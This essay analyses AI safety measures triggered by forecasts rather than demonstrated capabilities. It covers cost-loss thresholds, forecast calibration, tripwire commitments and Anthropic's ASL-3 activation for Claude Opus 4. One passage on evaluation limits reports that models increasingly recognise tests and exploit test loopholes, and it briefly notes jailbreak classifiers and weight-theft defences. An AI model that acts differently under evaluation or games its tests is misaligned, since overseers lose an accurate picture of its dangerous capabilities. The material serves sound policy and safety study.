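# Reversible AI safety measures triggered by forecasts instead of demonstrated capabilities

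## How a forecast can trigger a measure, and what makes the measure reversible

When an advanced AI model looks dangerous, its developer or the governments that oversee the developer can filter out requests for help with weapons, limit who may use the model, hold back its release or stop training its successor. Under many written rules, these measures start only after testers find that an existing model can do something dangerous. A forecast-triggered measure starts earlier, when someone judges that a dangerous capability, or the harm from it, is likely enough, even though nobody has observed it yet. Because that judgement may be wrong, the measure is provisional, meaning that whoever adopts it commits to review it and then confirm, change or lift it.

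Any such scheme has four parts. The trigger is the rule or decision that starts the measure. The certifier is the person, body or model whose probability estimate counts for the trigger. The other two parts are the measure itself and the exit rule, which is the condition, date or procedure for lifting the measure. In a storm evacuation, residents leave town (the measure) when a weather office (the certifier) puts the chance of landfall above a set level (the trigger), and they go home when the office cancels its warning (the exit rule).

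AI schemes are least developed on who certifies that a trigger has been met and how a measure ends. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies publish quite different danger thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to halt AI systems already in use, observes that existing stop provisions contain almost nothing on returning a halted system to use.

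### What can set off a measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates three kinds of threshold by what each one measures. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set another at 10^26. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, so it is an easy early filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. But it is only a proxy for what the model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would take a tenth as many in about seven months to two years.

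A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. A capability trigger starts a measure once tests or use show that a model has reached that level. AI companies' if-then commitments work this way, and Mengesha and colleagues describe the tests behind them as "tripwires rather than forecasts".

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three and the hardest to use, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions mainly on capabilities.

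A forecast trigger starts a measure when someone judges an event likely enough, before the event has been observed. The event may be a capability ("a model will be able to do this by June") or a harm, so a risk threshold is in effect a forecast trigger for harm. A compute threshold is not, strictly speaking, a forecast trigger, because it depends on whether a training run has already passed a set number of operations, such as 10^25. This is true even if the lawmakers who picked the number were guessing what such models would be able to do.

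Incidents can also trigger a measure. *The Law of Stop* recounts a government order that suspended a model made by the AI company Anthropic after someone demonstrated a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Both sides agreed that the bypass existed but disagreed about what was likely to follow from it, so whether the order was justified still depended on a forecast.

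A borderline case arises when testers can neither show that a model has a dangerous capability nor rule it out. Whoever must decide what to do then faces much the same choice as with a forecast, and has to weigh the probability that the capability exists, the drawbacks of acting and the loss that could result from not acting. Strictly, though, there is nothing to forecast, because the model already either has the capability or lacks it.

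### How likely is likely enough

Meteorologists have a rule for acting on a forecast, which is to take protective measures when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the potential loss. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain et al., 2021) traces the rule to a 1952 paper by Thompson. Murphy extended the model in 1976 to protection that reduces the loss without eliminating it.

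The derivation is short. Let C be the cost of the measure, L the loss if the event happens with no measure in place, and e the share of L that the measure prevents. Let p be the probability of the event if nobody takes the measure. (That makes p a conditional forecast, the probability of an event given a stated course of action.) Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C for certain, plus the part of the loss that gets through anyway, p(1 − e)L. Acting is the cheaper course when

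C + p(1 − e)L < pL

and this rearranges to

p > C/(eL).

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent half the damage from an event that would cost $10 billion. The preventable loss eL is then $5 billion, and the threshold is 0.4%, or one in 250. Someone who always acts when the probability is exactly at the threshold will act about 250 times for each real event. The other 249 activations are false alarms, meaning that the forecast event does not follow. The 250 activations cost $5 billion in total and prevent $5 billion in damage, so the policy breaks even. At any higher probability, it saves more than it costs, even when nearly every activation looks like a mistake.

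Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects cost-loss ratios from studies of weather users: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The imaginary AI safeguard has a lower ratio because the loss is so large relative to the cost. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same rule on a much smaller scale, to checking AI answers for faults. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 40%.

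The rule does not require experts to agree. If the threshold is 0.4% and expert estimates run from 1% to 50%, every estimate supports acting. This weakens a common objection to forecast triggers. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should not plan around predictions about AI, since expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They point to Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the official risk register from 2008 to 2020 and the resulting preparations failed against COVID-19, which spread through people without symptoms. Their argument is still a good one against preparing for only one scenario.

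L and e are less certain than the other numbers in the formula. Nobody has measured how much damage an AI catastrophe would do, and a large enough guess for L will justify almost any measure at almost any probability. If the safeguard prevents 5% of the damage instead of half, the threshold in the example rises tenfold, to 4%. So the formula constrains decisions only if somebody has to defend the estimates of L and e as well as p.

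False alarms may also cost more than C, because they can make people less likely to respond to later warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* estimates a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 for the fable, so the boy was right to shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to 90% of his shouts could have been false, but the villagers stopped coming after far fewer false alarms than that. If compliance falls as false alarms accumulate, the best threshold for warning rises steeply, reaching about 58% in the paper's simplest model when protection is very cheap relative to the loss. However, when the event is rare and the public is already intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold this way saves less than 5% of the average cost, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare. A binding rule avoids part of the problem because companies must comply regardless of past false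 alarms, but legislators can lose patience too.

By contrast, Stephenson (2025) argues in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* that someone who mainly fears ruin should accept more false alarms than the cost-loss rule allows, because that rule minimises average loss. In his example, the hazard occurs on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses are lowest with warnings on 8% of uneventful days, but keeping losses in the worst months as low as possible requires warnings on 23% of uneventful days.

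### When the safeguard takes months to build

The calculation so far assumes that a safeguard works as soon as someone orders it, but a company may often need months to train and test a filter or to harden a data centre against theft. The safeguard then has to be ready within the lead time, which is the time between the trigger and the event it anticipates. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the event arrives in three, it prevents nothing, so e is zero and the expense would not be justified even if the event were certain. If there is one chance in five of finishing in time, e drops on average from 0.5 to 0.1 and the threshold rises from 0.4% to 2%.

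Safeguards that take longer to build require an earlier decision, which usually means a less certain one. Take the same $20 million safeguard and a 1% chance that the event comes in six months. A better forecast will arrive in three months. There is one chance in ten that it will put the probability at 10%, and otherwise it will put it at zero. If the safeguard works instantly, it is better to wait for that forecast. The expected saving is $50 million either way, but waiting reduces the expected spending from $20 million to $2 million, so waiting is worth $48 million and acting now is worth $30 million. If the safeguard takes six months to build, acting now is still worth $30 million, but waiting is worth nothing because the safeguard would be finished too late.

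Splitting the work can recover most of the difference. Suppose $5 million of preparation today would cut the remaining building time to three months. The company prepares now and spends the other $15 million only if the forecast rises. That plan is worth $43.5 million, nearly as much as owning an instant safeguard.

### Whether anyone can trust the probability

The rule works only if the stated probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. A user with a threshold of 60% would have paid for protection that was not worth the money. Richardson's remedy for such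 bias is to relabel the forecasts, so that "80%" becomes "50%", but this requires enough past cases to work out the right label.

Good calibration does not make a forecaster useful, either. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two well-calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day. The other gives 50% every day. The score that Brier proposed tells them apart. For a yes-or-no event, take the forecast probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and average (f − o)² over all the forecasts. Lower is better. The forecaster who picks out the wet days scores 0 and the one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures.)

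When events are rare, both checks have too little data. A certifier who gives a 0.4% chance of some AI disaster every quarter for ten years makes 40 forecasts. If that figure is right, there is an 85% chance that the disaster never happens in that time. If the true probability is ten times higher, at 4% a quarter, there is still about a 20% chance that it never happens. A decade of forecasts would therefore reveal very little about the certifier's accuracy.

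The Brier score can even favor the worse forecaster. If the true probability is again 0.4%, someone who always answers zero will have an average score of 0.00400, and someone who always answers 1% will have 0.00402. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who would never trigger a measure comes out slightly ahead of the one whose answer was roughly right and would have led to the correct decision. *The problem with the Brier score* makes the same complaint in general terms and advises against using the score to choose between forecasts at all. Seismologists also have too few events, and they partly get around this by dividing the map into many small cells. The simulations in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) use between 2,000 and 20,000 cells when the probability per cell is one in a thousand. The first arrival of a dangerous AI capability can't be divided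 into many cases in a comparable way.

A certifier's record therefore has to come from more common, related questions, such as next year's scores on standard AI tests, in the hope that skill carries over. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that it does. Brier scores put too much weight on questions about common events. Rankings can also reward gambling, because a forecaster who commits to one outcome of a close election, and makes every related answer consistent with it, has about an even chance of an excellent score. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. The lack of data makes this worse, since hardly any record could prove such an estimate wrong.

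### The value of keeping options open

Economists offer another reason to act before the evidence is in, and it does not depend on a large L. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forest. The usual practice was to replace uncertain future benefits with their averages and compare the totals. Henry proved that this favors the irreversible option too often, even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

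Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, uses a two-period model to explain the value of keeping a choice open. Someone who leaves land undeveloped now can learn how valuable it is and then pick the better use. The expected value of that later choice is E[max(preserve, develop)]. A planner who commits today gets max(E[preserve], E[develop]), the larger of the two expected values, which is never more than the expected value of choosing later. The difference is the option value, which is the value of information that only someone who has not yet committed can use.

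Publishing model weights fits the pattern. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Suppose publication brings 10 units of benefit if the model proves harmless and does 50 units of harm if it proves dangerous, with a 10% chance of danger. Publishing today is worth 4 units on average, which is better than never publishing. Suppose also that six months of testing would establish whether the model is dangerous, and that the delay would lose 2 units of benefit if it is harmless. The developer should then wait, because testing first and publishing only if the model is harmless is worth 7.2 units on average.

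The answer reverses if the developer learns nothing from the six months of testing and publishes anyway, because the delay has then only destroyed value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing where ignorance cannot be resolved. The chapter also discusses the use of option value to justify postponing action on climate change, so as not to sink money into controls that may prove unnecessary. Warming continues during the delay, however, and may itself be permanent. The theory does not favour in advance either avoiding the unrecoverable cost of acting or avoiding the unrecoverable damage from waiting.

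AI policy has the same problem. A company that holds back a useful model cannot later make up for the months its users went without it, and a less careful rival may take the lead in the meantime. Governments that wait for firmer evidence also lose options, Barnett argues, because AI chips are spreading and training methods are improving in ways that would make later restraint much harder. He adds that nobody may recognise the point of no return when it arrives. He therefore proposes that governments act now to preserve their ability to restrain AI, whether or not they ever use it, and considers the burden relatively small.

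### How far each step can be undone

Whether option value favours a step depends on how much of it someone can take back.

| Step | How to undo it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on dangerous requests | Switch it off | The cost of building it; legitimate requests it blocked |
| Release delay | Release the model | Months of use and revenue; any lead a rival gained |
| Training pause | Resume from the last saved copy | The cost of idle chips and staff; time for every later model too |
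| Publishing model weights | No known way | Control over every copy |

The table includes publishing weights because a release delay often postpones it. Barnett sorts developments in AI into reversible, difficult to reverse and almost impossible to reverse, and he puts the release of a catastrophically dangerous model in the last group. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it. Barnett also puts the development of a catastrophically dangerous model in the last group, even if it is never released. A government that deleted one would struggle to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. On his view, a training pause can prevent an almost irreversible development that a release delay cannot, and this benefit has to be weighed against the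 pause's higher cost.

A measure that is easy to undo may still stay in place for years if nobody has a reason to lift it. A year without an incident is poor evidence that the forecast was wrong, because at a probability of 0.4% an incident was unlikely anyway, and the measure may have prevented one. An exit rule that requires the danger to be disproved could therefore keep the measure in place indefinitely.

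It makes more sense to ask for a fresh probability and compare it with the cost of carrying on, which is usually lower than the cost of starting. If $15 million of the $20 million safeguard went into building it and $5 million pays for a year's operation, the owner should keep it running while the yearly probability stays above 0.1%, a quarter of the level that justified starting. Some reluctance to lift a measure is therefore reasonable. Someone has to state the new probability to distinguish that reluctance from inertia, and an expiry date forces them to do so. A measure can also be lifted in steps. In the case *The Law of Stop* describes, the suspended Anthropic model came back in stages, each conditional on evidence, so that a mistake at one stage would not have exposed everyone at once.

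## Commitments that wait for a demonstrated capability

The main alternative to a forecast trigger is a promise that takes effect once a model has shown what it can do. Anthropic published the first company policy built on such promises in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this kind of commitment. Under the commitments he describes, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they are not ready.

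### From tripwire to pause

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could do the job of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer would also want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely, by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. A model that could do the same would make that coaching available to everyone with access to it.

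The developer first defines a tripwire, Karnofsky's name for a capability threshold. In the example, a model crosses the tripwire when its advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky assumes the user has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

In the most informative test, novices would try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could responsibly run it. Testers can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were relatively quick and simple, such as sets of questions on biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is much easier than advising on a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire,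 but a high score doesn't show that a model is close to it.

The safeguards must reliably keep even a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. They must also make it very unlikely that a terrorist group obtains the weights, because anyone who has them can remove the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both must not release or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that a model is approaching the tripwire.

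In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024), the best-known advocate of tripwires, reserves such commitments for safeguards that are expensive or hard to build, and for threats that could plausibly do more than $10 billion or $100 billion of damage. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, he says, developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, which amounts to accepting a forecast trigger. This agrees with the cost-loss rule, under which a low probability justifies a cheap measure.

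### The case for waiting

A demonstration is evidence other people can check. If a model exploits a software flaw in a test, it can do at least that much, and a second team can repeat the test. Barnett and Thiergart accept this point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), although most of their paper is about what tests cannot establish. A forecast that gives a 5% chance of the same ability by next summer can't be checked in this way, because it is compatible with either outcome.

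Checking still requires agreement on what counts as a pass. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common series of minimum thresholds for cyberattack capability. A model crosses the lowest if it can complete a full attack at all. The proposal applies this test to a lower confidence bound, so that one lucky run is not enough to cross it. Crossing a threshold would prompt closer scrutiny, but the release decision would still depend on the company's safeguards and a wider assessment of risk.

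The burden also falls mainly on developers whose models warrant it. A model without the tripwire capability needs testing, but its developer does not have to restrict its users or protect its weights against terrorists.

People can also agree on the rule without agreeing about dates. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can support the same commitment as someone who never expects them, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond tests. Dates are hard to base a rule on because forecasts vary so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A survey one year earlier had given a median of 2060 for the first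 of these.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that demonstrated capabilities should be the main guide for security and safety policy. In their view, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells access to it. But they want these policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building testing capacity too soon. Their advice is therefore to use forecasts to decide when to prepare, but to wait for a demonstrated capability before imposing the measure.

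They are wary of making even the second step automatic. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would reassess when AI systems reach a milestone, such as completing software projects that last several weeks on their own.

### Preparing without a prediction

A government can also avoid forecasting by preparing only measures that would help in many different futures. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to identify them. They collect 28 crisis scenarios, chosen for variety rather than likelihood, and list 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether each action would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what harm it might do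 to others.

Their pilot covered only 13 of the 65 actions, with at most two ratings each, so they treat the rankings as illustrations. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. Twelve of the 13 actions generally needed preparation before the crisis. The order changed when they counted only actions that could decisively alter a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model in 32%.

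This is a good argument for hiring technical staff, settling which agency is in charge and granting the necessary legal powers now. It is a weaker argument for an expensive measure that makes sense only in some futures, such as a training pause. The authors acknowledge that their method identifies what a government should have ready but not when to invest in measures for particular contingencies. The method also still relies on some prediction, because if every scenario counts equally, the number of scenarios of each type acts as a set of weights. They note that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks.

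### Waiting for a capability or waiting for harm

Whether if-then planning is only reactive, as critics commonly complain, depends on the trigger. A government could promise to regulate once investigators prove that someone built a bioweapon with essential help from AI and caused substantial harm. Such a promise would be easy to pass, but the first case might be a catastrophe. To be proactive, the government could promise to act once a controlled study finds that volunteers with the model complete the hard steps and volunteers without it fail. Likewise, a government could wait until a model is spreading across the internet and doing damage, or it could act when tests show that a model has many of the skills it would need to survive there.

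The proactive trigger still depends on something testers have observed, so it keeps most of the advantages of a demonstration. But someone has to fund the studies before anyone knows whether the danger is real. A sensible budget depends on how likely the danger seems, how much earlier the tests would reveal it, and how often they would be wrong. These estimates are also forecasts, but a mistaken one wastes testing money rather than delaying a product.

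### What the tests can miss

Failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test where GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Chance can also mislead testers. A model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying.

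Models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Testers also look only for dangers that someone has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might spot biological threats that people have missed. One of Karnofsky's criteria for choosing a tripwire is that the capability might emerge relatively soon, so if forecasters wrongly expect a capability to arrive late, the test for it can go unwritten. Forecasters cannot name a capability that no one has imagined either, and the best protection against such a capability is probably a safeguard that works against many threats, such as strong security for model weights.

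To address the weakness of existing tests, Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that succeeds may still lack the real capability, but no practical test remains that could settle the question. He argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act. This means acting on a probability, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it switched on safeguards because it could not rule out a capability. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, wrote in his February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had overestimated how well such tests would inform the world about AI risks.

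### When the safeguard is not ready

Waiting for a demonstration leaves the developer no lead time to build safeguards, and the pause is supposed to make up for that. If a filter takes six months to build and testers find the capability before work on it begins, the developer holds the model back for six months.

Waiting for a demonstrated capability can cost a developer more than acting on a forecast. Suppose again that a safeguard costs $20 million, and that a six-month delay would cost the developer $2 billion. Building early costs $20 million whether or not the capability appears, while waiting costs $2.02 billion if it appears and nothing if it does not. Building early is cheaper on average once the chance of the capability exceeds about 1%, even for a developer who gives no weight to the catastrophe. Karnofsky expects companies to reason this way. He says one benefit of if-then commitments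 is that a company can estimate when its models will reach a tripwire and hire enough people to have the safeguards ready.

The calculation changes if the developer would not really pause, because it then saves the $2 billion and releases the model without the safeguard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he defended Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to do so. GovAI thinks it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse. Much of the case for waiting depends on a credible pause, because the capability may arrive months before the protection. Jason Abaluck, an economist who also criticises tripwires, would let AI forecasters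 trigger regulation.

A developer that pauses may still do so too late. Thieves can take a model's weights before its release, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that training or internally using a powerful model that has harmful aims could itself lead to a loss of control. Karnofsky's example partly allows for this by forbidding a developer without good security to store a model that has the tripwire capability. But a developer cannot test a model before it exists, so to obey the rule it has to decide when to stop training using results from a weaker model.

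### The forecast inside a safety margin

Developers therefore set a warning threshold below the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's original policy, which Karnofsky quotes, measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both better algorithms and more computing power. The company wanted the threshold to be six times below the dangerous level, and it planned to test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the threshold at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. It is then still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, so training can continue during testing.

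This margin relies on a conditional forecast that, if training continues through another sixfold increase, the dangerous capability will not appear before then. Barnett and Thiergart consider such assumptions poorly supported. In the intended case, a milder warning capability appears well before the dangerous one, and testers notice it in time. But the gap may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous capability appears between two tests. A single cause may also produce both capabilities at once, with no warning.

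The time the margin provides depends on a second forecast, of how fast effective compute will grow. If it grows tenfold in a year, a factor of six lasts about nine months and the last factor of 1.5 lasts about two. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, both periods halve. Some developers set the margin directly in months, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. They then have to decide which test results mean that a model is that many months from the threshold.

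The margin must also cover what people do with a model after its release. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even for GPT-2, it is difficult to rule out that later improvements in the software around the model will make it dangerous. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to do harm therefore needs a large margin, and its size should depend on how much those improvements will add to the model's capabilities.

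Some companies include forecasts in their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" its Critical level of capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines alert thresholds meant to flag when a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may reset the threshold. It may also test more often if rapid progress has left too little margin before the critical level. The alert thresholds therefore work as forecast triggers subject to review, but Google both sets them and judges whether an alert was false.

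A tripwire with a margin still requires less forecasting than a predicted date, because it starts from an observed test result and the prediction usually covers only the next few months of progress. But outsiders can't tell from a margin of six times, or of six months, how likely the developer thinks the margin is to fail. A developer could publish that probability with each alert. If training continued, the next round of tests would show whether the model had reached the dangerous level, and outsiders could start a record of the developer's calibration. That record would be only as reliable as the tests for the dangerous capability.

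## Safeguards switched on because a capability could not be ruled out

Anthropic gave up its sixfold safety margin after about a year. In its October 2024 review of that year, included on Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin. Staff could not confidently predict a margin with the techniques they had, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need numerical predictions later.

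The revised policy asked only for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company now had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, because tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or prove too strict. If it could not, it had to apply the stronger safeguards. Under this rule, a developer no longer has to predict when a capability will arrive, but it must act whenever its tests cannot settle whether a model has that capability. Anthropic faced this situation seven months later.

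### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, the baseline, the company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and defends their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds protections against skilled non-state attackers. A model requires ASL-3 if, for example, it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

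When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it judged the model to be far enough below this threshold for ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and the company expected its successors to be near or past the threshold soon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company then decided to protect its next most advanced model at ASL-3 even if it had not yet established that this was necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start finding their faults early.

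This trigger was a forecast, though it had no stated probability, and it gave Anthropic some time to prepare. Before the next model came out, the company put the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outside researchers to look for ways around them.

Tests of that next model, Claude Opus 4, gave a second reason to act. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including some about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. These results did not establish that it could significantly help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic was still evaluating this when it released the model in May 2025, and said that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that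 it was not near the threshold.

Anthropic presented its activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as voluntary, since its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". But under the rule it had adopted in 2024, the inconclusive tests would have made ASL-3 compulsory anyway. The main benefit of the earlier forecast was that the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to hold the model back while it built them.

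### What the safeguards did

The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow class of information. At first they covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses and generated synthetic examples of each.

Anthropic used the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections. It was less concerned with single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, because its experts thought a weapon-maker would need repeated help over a long period. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

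Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to protect the weights. One required anyone who wanted access to the weights to get a second person's approval. A more experimental control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights take up so much space that a low enough limit gives the owner time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for instance, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to tighten them until theft would be slow enough to notice.

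Anthropic reported that the classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests. It later described the cost of the whole package as reasonable, so the cost-loss rule could justify the safeguards even if the model probably lacked the capability. That matters because Anthropic expressed its uncertainty in words, and "could not rule out" is compatible with a chance of 1% or 60%.

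### An exit with no deadline

Anthropic stated in May 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4, and that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It set no deadline and did not commit to lifting the protections. The condition was also looser than Anthropic's policy, which required ASL-3 unless a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A model just short of the threshold would have met the condition, but the policy would still have required ASL-3.

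Anthropic's published policy record shows no sign that the company ever used the exit. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been working to improve the safeguards since it activated them. The changelog, which runs to July 2026, lists no removal or weakening of them after activation. In the July policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections, although the details may change, and GovAI points out that this commitment holds whatever competitors do. The promise covers models that reach the threshold, so Anthropic could still exempt one that it showed to be well below, but for its leading models the provisional safeguards have become a permanent minimum.

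The changelog does show that Anthropic loosened one requirement shortly before activation. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible.

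Anthropic never obtained the evidence that could have justified lifting the safeguards. In February 2026 it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, conducted in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

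Because of this delay, a trial can confirm that safeguards were needed but can hardly ever justify lifting them. Suppose a trial takes eight months and finds that novices with the model do no better than novices without it. That result clears the tested model but not the stronger one released in the meantime, so the safeguards stay on. If the novices with the model do much better, the result very probably applies to the stronger model too. For lifting the safeguards to be a practical option, Anthropic would have needed either a much faster test or a way to extrapolate from an old model to a new one, and its 2024 review had found that it could not make such predictions with confidence.

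Anthropic was probably still right to keep the safeguards, because each stronger model was more likely to have the capability and the company had already paid to build the protections. But the exit rule did not require Anthropic to publish a finding on Opus 4 itself, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the original activation was a false alarm.

The ambiguity also limited the precaution's effect outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but in 2026 it concluded that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A company can filter its own product because it suspects a risk, but it needs much better evidence to ask a competitor to do the same.

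### Writing the report without reaching a verdict

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Once a model crossed that threshold, the policy required a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing harmful aims of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

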